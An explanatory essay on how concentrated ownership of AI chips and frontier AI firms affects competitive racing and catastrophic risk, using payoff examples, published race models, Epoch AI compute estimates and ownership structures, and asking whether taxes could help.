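# Concentrated ownership of AI compute and AI firms: its effect on racing and catastrophic risk, and whether taxes could help

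## Why ownership could matter to a race between AI firms

Ownership of AI is concentrated when a few owners hold most of the chips used to train and run advanced AI systems, or most of the shares and votes in the companies that build those systems. Chip ownership is already highly concentrated. A few very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), hold most of the chips, and some also own stakes in younger AI companies that rent the chips. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether concentrated ownership makes an AI disaster more or less likely, and about whether governments could lower the danger by taxing the wealth that AI brings its owners.

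Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI company uses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists three uses for it: serving customers, research that makes systems more capable, and research that makes them less likely to do harm. All three draw on the same chips, so a company that gives more to safety has less for its customers or its next system. Few companies can afford much compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A frontier AI firm builds systems at or near the highest capability then available. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is also a hyperscaler.

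Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm that people could not easily reverse. Its forms include a seizure of power with AI's help and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Writers define the term differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never fully recover. Economic models of racing mostly don't make this distinction, because they define a catastrophe as whatever ends every firm's profits at once.

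Safety investment is the money, staff, compute and time that a firm devotes to making its systems less dangerous. It includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and holding back a finished product for another month of tests. A rival might use that month to get ahead. Race dynamics is this pressure on each competitor to go faster and take more risk because others might arrive first.

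AI firms' own chief executives describe the pressure to race. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, but insisted that his company could not do it alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that other chief executives voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

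Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, described the problem early in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies ordinarily have reasons to make their products safe, since customers pay less for dangerous goods and courts and regulators punish the companies that sell them. Askell and colleagues thought these reasons were weaker in AI, because buyers can hardly judge the safety of a complex system and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Competition weakens safety further. A company that spends less on safety to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives them a reason to cut safety too. Eventually, even the winner might gain little from winning. Drug companies also race to market, but they don't usually behave this way. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation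 was that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure already make a dangerous drug expensive for the company that sells it.

As a kind of worst case, they assumed that companies are motivated only by profit, though they did not believe this. They also assumed that being first is profitable, but conceded that it may not be, since late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers.

### A race between two firms

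In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, two firms compete for a prize of 100. The prize is the extra value that goes to the winner, beyond what every surviving firm keeps. For simplicity, the loser keeps nothing.

If both firms are careful, there is no catastrophe and each wins half the time, so each expects 50. If one rushes while the other takes care, the rusher wins 80% of the time, but its rushing creates a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both firms with nothing. The rusher therefore expects 80% of 80, which is 64, and its careful rival expects 80% of 20, which is 16. If both rush, each adds its own 20% risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the chance of catastrophe is 36% and each firm expects half of 64, which is 32.

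| Firm A | Firm B | Chance of catastrophe | A expects | B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| rushes | careful | 20% | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| careful | rushes | 20% | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| rushes | rushes | 36% | 32 | 32 | 64 |

If B is careful, A expects 50 from being careful and 64 from rushing. If B rushes, A expects 16 from being careful and 32 from rushing. A therefore does better by rushing in either case. B faces the same payoffs, so both rush and each expects 32, when each would have expected 50 if both had been careful. If one owner held both firms, it would collect the prize whichever firm won, so only the total would matter to it. The total is 100 if both are careful, 80 if one rushes and 64 if both rush, so the owner would have both firms be careful.

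When A rushes against a careful B, B's expected winnings fall by 34. Of that, 30 is lost because A has become more likely to win the prize. The other 4 is B's share of the added danger, which A ignores when deciding whether to rush. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than whoever creates it an externality, and Gan calls this version the hazard externality. It is the smaller part of the problem in this example. If A had to pay B those 4, it would still rush, because it would expect 60 from rushing and 50 from being careful. Gan's own model, with three firms and inputs that are mostly assumptions, also gives the contest for the prize the larger role in its baseline.

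This result depends on the payoffs. If rushing did nothing for a firm's odds of winning, A would expect only 40 from it and neither firm would race, so the doubt about whether being first benefits a firm is serious. The result also depends on how much danger each rushing firm adds. If that figure rose from 20% to above 37.5%, with everything else unchanged, a firm with a careful rival would do better not to rush. Above 60%, it would do better not to rush even if its rival did. Between those two values, each firm would want to do whatever the other did, so the outcome would depend on trust. At 20%, trust does not help, because A would rush even if it were certain that B would not. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern of three zones in a much richer model.

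Fear of catastrophe may slow firms less than the two-firm example suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms all racers equally, so the harm cancels out when each racer compares possible times to deploy. In that model, a worse catastrophe doesn't slow any of them down. In the two-firm example, however, a firm that holds back removes its own part of the danger. Which model better describes frontier AI firms depends on how much a firm believes its own restraint would make the world safer, and how strongly it believes a rival would do the same dangerous thing anyway.

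### From ownership to risk

Ownership could change the result by three routes: how many rivals decide separately, who can bargain with whom, and who bears the losses.

Common ownership, in which the same investor holds stakes in several competing firms, reduces the number of separate decisions less than a single owner of both firms would. Suppose the people who run each firm count some fraction of the rival's expected winnings as their own, because their shareholders own part of both. With the payoffs above, once that fraction passed about 41%, neither firm would abandon care while the other remained careful. Once it passed 50%, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Those are large fractions, and the shareholder would also need votes or some other say in decisions, since one who only collects dividends cannot slow a firm down. An owner of two firms also cannot control a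 third. If the owner could keep out every future rival, the race would end, but Askell and colleagues thought that such a firm would probably face less market pressure to be safe, though still some.

Bargaining matters because frontier AI firms that own few chips must get them from others. A supplier could make safety a condition of the deal, but it could equally prefer a race if firms in a hurry buy more chips. Customers also have some leverage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on an AI system and bear costs when it is unsafe. In this model, the provider can charge them more for a safer system, and competition among them generally raises the provider's spending on safety. The model leaves out catastrophic risk, so it is evidence only about failures that cost customers money.

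Governments bargain with the same few companies. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and does not address speed. Agreement is presumably easier to reach with so few companies, but each may also be harder to overrule. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, argued that race dynamics directly increase the giant providers' lobbying for deregulation.

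Most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would hurt have no say in any AI firm. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, because private companies have less reason to pay to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Lawsuits only partly correct this, since a company cannot pay out more than it has. Askell and colleagues expected companies to give too little weight to disasters whose damages would exceed that limit. The type of owner may matter here, because a hyperscaler has other large businesses that a catastrophe could destroy, while a start-up has little to lose except its place in the race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many start-ups, falling behind is probably a more pressing threat to survival than liability for a rare disaster.

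But even a sole owner weighs only its own losses. In the example, the owner chose to be careful because the prize was worth 100 whether or not it rushed. If rushing one of the firms made the prize worth more than 125, perhaps by bringing it years sooner, the owner would rush, because an 80% chance of that prize would be worth more than 100 on average. Everyone else would then face a one-in-five chance of catastrophe that they had no part in choosing.

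Private and shared interests also differ when one firm's spending would benefit both. Safety research is often a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and so it tends to be underfunded. Suppose both firms are rushing, and one of them could spend 10 to develop and publish a technique that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 36% to 20%. Each firm's expected payoff, before the cost, would rise from 32 to 40. Neither firm would pay 10 to gain 8, although together they would gain 16. A single owner of both firms would pay, and a government could pay with tax revenue. Grey and Segerie describe this problem among AI developers, each of whom gains when others invest in safety and is tempted to leave the expense to them.

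### The questions in dispute

This raises the questions of whether concentrated ownership increases or reduces the risk of catastrophe, and whether taxes can slow the race or pay for safety work that the firms will not fund themselves.

Some argue that having fewer competing firms would reduce the pressure to hurry, and so reduce risk. Others argue that concentrated ownership is itself dangerous because it gives power to a few people. Supporters of taxing AI wealth and sharing it say this would fund public goods such as alignment research and weaken the incentive to race. Sceptics reply that the race would go on much as before, because in the example, rushing is still the better choice after a tax that takes the same fraction of every payoff.

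## Who owns the chips and who controls the firms

AI is made up of several industries, and a few companies can dominate one while many compete in another. The chip industry is the most closely measured.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly as TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's estimates put the five companies' share lower, at about two thirds, but also showed it rising, from around 60%. As of late November 2026, the series had no data after 2025.

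These figures measure computing power because chips differ too much for a simple count to be useful. Epoch AI compares the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second with the number for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so it counts as 2.3 H100 equivalents. The unit ignores memory and software, so two groups of chips with the same total in H100 equivalents may not be equally useful.

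Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI infers most of the ownership figures from the sellers' side. For Nvidia, it starts with total sales. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers), usually about half, and Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them. It then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Analysts' figures for 2024 implied that Meta provided about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At the same share in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have shrunk in a year when AI was presumably driving that spending up, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also adds a few per cent to the hyperscalers' chip counts because they pay less per chip than smaller customers. It assigns all of the chips that Google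 and Amazon design to the company that designed them. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a median and a range.

The weakest inputs are probably the hyperscalers' shares of Nvidia's sales in 2025, which rest heavily on analysts' figures for 2024. The range for Google's TPUs is also wide, at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100 equivalents. Even at the bottom of that range, Google would own just over 4 million in total, more than the median estimate for Microsoft, which comes second. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The top of that range would raise Chinese companies' share of world compute from about 5% to about 13%, but it would not reduce the hyperscalers' share, because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips came through smaller buyers.

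### How concentrated is that?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of every owner's percentage share. A market with a single owner scores 10,000, and one with ten equal owners scores 1,000. Squaring gives large owners more weight, so the index is higher when one company has a much larger share than the rest than when several have equal shares.

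Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch AI's estimate of each hyperscaler's AI compute. Epoch AI also has estimates for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The table compares these estimates with a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

| Owner | H100 equivalents (millions) | Share of world total | Share squared |
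|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.75% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 4.35 | 21.7% | 0 to 91 |
| **Total** | **20** | **100%** | **1,265 to 1,356** |

The second-to-last row gives a range because there is no full breakdown of the smaller owners. If there are thousands of them, they add almost nothing to the index. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so at the other extreme there could be about five more companies nearly its size, which would add 91.

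Seven or eight equal owners would produce about the same index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 and moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800, so the ownership of AI chips is only moderately concentrated. But an AI firm that wants to rent chips has fewer choices than the index suggests, because Meta has no cloud business and uses its chips itself.

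Chip design is much more concentrated than chip ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales by the end of 2025 at more than 13 million H100 equivalents, about 65% of the world total. Google's TPUs make up almost another 20%. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,600. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites a higher share for Nvidia, 90%, but that figure is for 2023 and covers only graphics processors, which excludes TPUs.

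Competition among developers of AI models has increased. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also finds that the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from 2 to 8 over three years. Developers typically hold such a position for only a few months. From roughly January 2024 to April 2026, the quality-adjusted price of using a language model fell by nearly 80%.

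This is good evidence that customers have a choice, but weaker evidence about how many firms are racing to build the most capable systems, because a developer can be among the eight with a cheap model of middling quality. The number of firms with enough compute to train a leading system is probably more informative about the race.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute rather than owning the chips. At a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, two other companies own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the compute but has no known stake in the site. Epoch AI counts those chips as Oracle's.

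Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | Median (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | its parent, Google |
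| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | its own data centres |

The figure for OpenAI is relatively reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculated how many chips that could run. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave a similar result, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it is based mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, though its chips may have been cheaper, or much of its capacity may have arrived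 late in the year. The figures for Google and Meta are uncertain because outsiders don't know how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

Google owned about three times as much compute as any of these developers used, but it is not clear that Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud division, whose customers include Anthropic. Much of the rest supports other Google products.

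The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 31% of all those sold. Chips take time to install, and Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running at the end of 2025. The five would have used between 38% and 51% of that total, though Epoch AI's best guess is less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, systems that choose adverts and social media posts, and models for video, biology and robotics.

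### Who owns and controls the firms

An ordinary share gives its holder part of a company's profits and a vote on how the company is run, but Anthropic has separated the two. It sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a price that valued it at about $1.4 trillion. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, a filing shortly before the sale put Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Amazon also holds loans that can turn into shares, which would raise its stake to 23.8% if all of them converted. But both companies hold a class of stock that has no votes.

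Anthropic's seven founders hold about 61% of the votes on general shareholder matters but have a claim on only about 13% of the profits. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company they jointly own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes, and each founder has about another 1.6% through ordinary shares. The 13% estimate counts their stock options and uses the total number of shares that Amazon's stake implies. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to be independent experts in fields such as AI safety and public policy, and the share that gives the trust this power has no financial value, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

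This matters for the argument that common ownership could calm a race. Google owns one leading developer outright and part of another, so it gains something if Anthropic wins. But Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic is well below the about 41% needed to keep both firms careful in the two-firm example, and its shares carry no votes, so it cannot use them to make Anthropic slow down. Google and Amazon might still be able to make demands of Anthropic as suppliers of its chips.

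Nvidia, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and the chip designer AMD were among the buyers of Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside its public offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Some of these investors also sell to Anthropic. In late 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic after it committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, which cites Reuters. Critics call such deals circular financing because an investor's money can return to it as revenue and make both companies look more valuable.

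A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI but owns only a minority of it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27% of the company, while the foundation held about 26% and kept the right to appoint the board. OpenAI has raised more money since then, which has probably reduced both percentages.

A cloud company can also profit from an AI firm without owning any of it. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI received 20% of that revenue until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026 and now receives none. Anthropic, by contrast, counts all the revenue from sales through cloud companies as its own and then pays them a share, which reportedly came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of its revenue.

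xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of the chips it used. It has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has also become a supplier to a competitor. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first large data centre and part of its second, for up to $15 billion a year.

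Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong entirely to their parents. Special shares give the founders of both parent companies a majority of the votes, so outside shareholders could not force either lab to go faster or slower.

### Why ownership is concentrated, and whether that is changing

The most obvious cause is cost. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Mint puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, so the commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at that rate. Few young companies could persuade suppliers and investors to accept such a promise. The hyperscalers can draw on the profits of their older businesses. The OECD cites capital spending of $400 billion by the five largest US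 technology companies in 2025 and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

Chip supply also favours the largest buyers. Epoch AI cites an industry estimate that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies, and Google and Amazon can partly avoid Nvidia by designing their own chips. A new chip designer would have to spend years on development and then persuade customers to leave software written for Nvidia's products. But Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies to resist concentration among its customers, since a few dominant buyers could bargain its prices down.

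A model developer's lead can help it get further ahead. The OECD, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra among others, describes several ways this could happen. Users generate data that helps improve a model, which attracts more users. Customers who have built their work around one system find it costly to switch. AI systems may also help to develop their successors, and a company may give preferred partners early access to its best models. These are reasons to expect concentration in future, but so far the OECD's counts show the number of developers growing, partly because openly published models have lowered the cost of entry.

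Some signs suggest that chip ownership could become less concentrated. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. The five hyperscalers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue that quarter. Earlier in 2025, the cloud companies among them provided about half even without Meta. Nvidia also attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to projects meant to strengthen AI in countries outside the United States, and most of these projects probably belong to smaller companies.

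AI firms may also become significant owners of chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google-designed TPUs directly from the chip company Broadcom, and that about 600,000 of them were expected in 2026. By Epoch AI's conversion, these would equal about 1.4 million H100s, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI had not confirmed how many had arrived, and the ownership of the data centre that may house them is complicated.

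The use of compute may be growing more concentrated. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total about tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably growing faster than OpenAI. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, if the two firms together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. As their share rose, their growth would depend more on how fast the industry could build new compute, and AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

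## The case that fewer competing firms means less risk

If OpenAI and Anthropic came to use most of the world's compute, fewer firms could afford to compete at the frontier. In several models by economists and AI researchers, that would make a catastrophe less likely. A firm with few rivals has a good chance of winning without gambling, so it has more to lose by gambling than a firm with many rivals, which probably won't win by being careful.

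### More teams, fewer precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this reasoning into a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

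A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. An enmity of 1 makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, and the size of that gain doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. The cost is a higher risk of disaster if it wins, but with n equal teams it wins only one time in n. As n grows, the expected cost therefore shrinks while the gain stays the same. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which happens when

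precautions = (range of skill) ÷ (enmity × n),

or at full precautions if that figure is above 1. Once precautions are below full, doubling the number of teams halves them.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own skill, and when every team knows every team's skill. The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 1 and a skill range of 2, so the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams counts twice as much as the gap between full precautions and none.

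| Teams | Chance of disaster if no skills are known | If each team knows only its own | If all skills are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, the danger rises with the number of teams. Halving the enmity lowers the danger for five teams to 20%, 44% and 45%. Common ownership should also lower the danger by reducing enmity, but if money were all that mattered, Google's stake in Anthropic would reduce Google's enmity only from 1 to about 0.86.

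The model has one exception, which arises when each team knows only its own skill. Only unskilled teams then take risks, and with many teams, the winner is unlikely to be one of them, so extra teams make the race safer if skill matters enough. At an enmity of 0.5 and a skill range of 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues thought splitting up teams would help only in very specific situations, and that encouraging them to merge was the better policy.

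They were more surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Teams that learn they are almost level have a strong reason to cut precautions, so the danger in the table is greatest when all skills are public. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, found that this result depends on assuming that the team with the highest score always wins. When a small lead only makes a team somewhat more likely to win, public information is often safer than private information, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The effect of enmity remains after this change. Emery and colleagues also modeled races in which the losers' systems can cause disasters, and found that these races are more dangerous, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

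Their model has only two teams, so it doesn't test whether a third would increase the risk. It does suggest that a race is usually less intense when a small lead matters less to who wins. The OECD's finding that developers' leads usually last only months is some evidence that small leads have not been decisive so far. Firms might still expect a lead in building the first system that can improve itself to be decisive.

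### Racing when success is a bad bet

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model of why firms might race even when they expect to regret winning. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to build AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

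When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend a larger part of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the chance of catastrophe, given that some firm builds AGI, is higher.

Building AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so if others are racing anyway, it may as well try to win.

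Firms may race to build AGI even when the winner's expected payoff is negative. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, that a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and that competition has pushed the chance of catastrophe up to 60%. The winner's expected payoff is 40% of 100 minus 60% of 100, or −20. A firm that lets a rival win faces the same 60% chance of losing 100 but has no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −60. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it than let a rival do so.

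This may help explain why some chief executives warn about AI while spending heavily to build it. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may have selfish reasons to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each firm be more careful without falling behind. Racing and asking for rules are therefore compatible, though this does not show that any particular executive is sincere.

The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the conditional risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. One plausible reason is that a firm that expects a valuable success will spend part of any new money on protecting it. Dziuda concluded that governments might do best to limit the number of competitors and then support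 those that remain.

This implies that a few firms with ample compute could be safer than many with little, and that investors who supply more chips to a crowded race make it more dangerous. But earlier arrival would give governments and outside researchers less time to prepare. No one knows the real critical number. It presumably depends on how likely firms think a catastrophe is and how much they would lose in one, and they disagree about both.

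Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a government-backed AI project that put safety first could lower the risk by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Such a project would add a competitor, so a new entrant's priorities can matter more than the number of existing firms.

### How much delay a racing firm will accept

Gan goes further than either model by quantifying the race. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed research share, the fraction of its compute used to make its systems more capable. It uses another 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers.

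The danger is modeled as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe might occur each month. The monthly hazards add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If H is 1.39, the probability is 75%.

Arriving a month later lowers total risk by giving safety researchers time to learn more before the most dangerous systems exist, but raises it because firms spend another month running systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction the value of a month, V. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, V would be negative and even a single owner would have no reason to wait.

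Take N identical firms, and ask whether one of them should arrive a month later than planned.

1. Each firm's own work creates one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a month's delay by one firm reduces the total by V/N.
2. The firm gets its money a month later, which costs it a fraction r of its expected payoff, where r is the monthly discount rate.
3. The firm also becomes less likely to win. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^k, where k is the contest sensitivity. Starting from a one-in-N chance, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by about k(N − 1)/N².
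4. Let p be the prize's share of everything the firms would own if they all survived. The prize is then worth Np times what each firm can expect to get. Multiplying this by the lost chance of winning gives a cost of k(N − 1)p/N.

The firm accepts the delay only if the hazard it avoids is at least as large as the two costs:

V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the bar that a month of delay has to clear:

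**V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p**

A common rule delays every firm by a month, so no firm's odds of winning change. Since the industry also saves all of V, the threshold is only r.

In Gan's baseline there are three firms, r is 0.25% a month, k is 0.075 and p is 0.5. With that k, a firm with a one-year lead over two level rivals wins 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. Nr is 0.75% and k(N − 1)p is 7.5%, so the bar for a racing firm is about 8.3%, 33 times the 0.25% under a common rule. Of that 8.3%, ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

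Gan varies the number of firms while keeping the prize at three times what each surviving firm holds apart from it. The prize's share p then falls as firms join, but the threshold still rises.

| Who decides | Bar for a month's delay | Research share | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing firms | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
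| Three racing firms | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing firms | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Five firms give the same result as four, because research cannot take more than 95% of compute once 5% has gone to safety.

Setting N to 1 in the formula gives a bar of r, because a single firm has no rival and bears all of the industry's hazard. On Gan's assumptions, a monopoly would therefore be as cautious as an industry under a common rule, with a 6% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%. This is probably the most favourable result for the view that concentration reduces risk.

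In the table, a partial merger from three firms to two lowers the probability by 22 points, to 53%. That is about a third of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Gan also calculates that the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than a year would lower the probability for three firms to 47%. Most of the benefit comes from having a single decision-maker, which an enforced rule could achieve without a merger.

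The share of racing that comes from the contest depends on which cause of racing is removed first. If speed no longer affected who won, each firm would still ignore two thirds of the hazard it created, but the bar would fall to 0.75% and the probability of catastrophe to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If instead each firm first had to count all the hazard it created while still competing for the prize, the bar would fall to 2.75% and the probability to 33%. Removing the contest after that would close the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

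The two causes make each other worse. A firm that counts only a third of the hazard it creates behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from a better chance at the prize. A policy that reduces either cause would therefore help more than we would expect from that cause's term in the formula alone. In Gan's model, publishing all research immediately would remove both causes, though real publication is far less complete and immediate.

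### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents these figures as illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from the behaviour of real firms. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing firms would put half of their compute into research, then chose the value of k that produces this result. Gan therefore attributes to the contest the 7.5 points that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. If real firms put less of their compute into research, or race because their leaders enjoy it, the contest's true contribution could be much lower.

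The results are sensitive to k. Halving k lowers the probability of catastrophe with three firms from 75% to 49%, a bigger change than removing one firm. Doubling k raises the probability to 81%.

All of these figures are smaller if the assumed probability at full speed is lower. If it is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second. Below about 12%, no value of k produces the assumed research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Those answers don't assume a race at full speed, so the figure for such a race should be higher, but many researchers might still put it below that threshold.

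The effect of the number of firms also depends on how one divides the hazard among them. In the table, a given research share creates the same total hazard however many firms there are. Adding a firm therefore makes each one responsible for a smaller part, which is one reason the bar rises. Gan also tries a version in which every firm adds a fixed amount of hazard. The bar is then 7.5% for two firms, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each firm races hardest when there are three, and additional rivals make each firm slightly more careful. Total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates, from one firm to five, but it does so because there are more places where something can go wrong.

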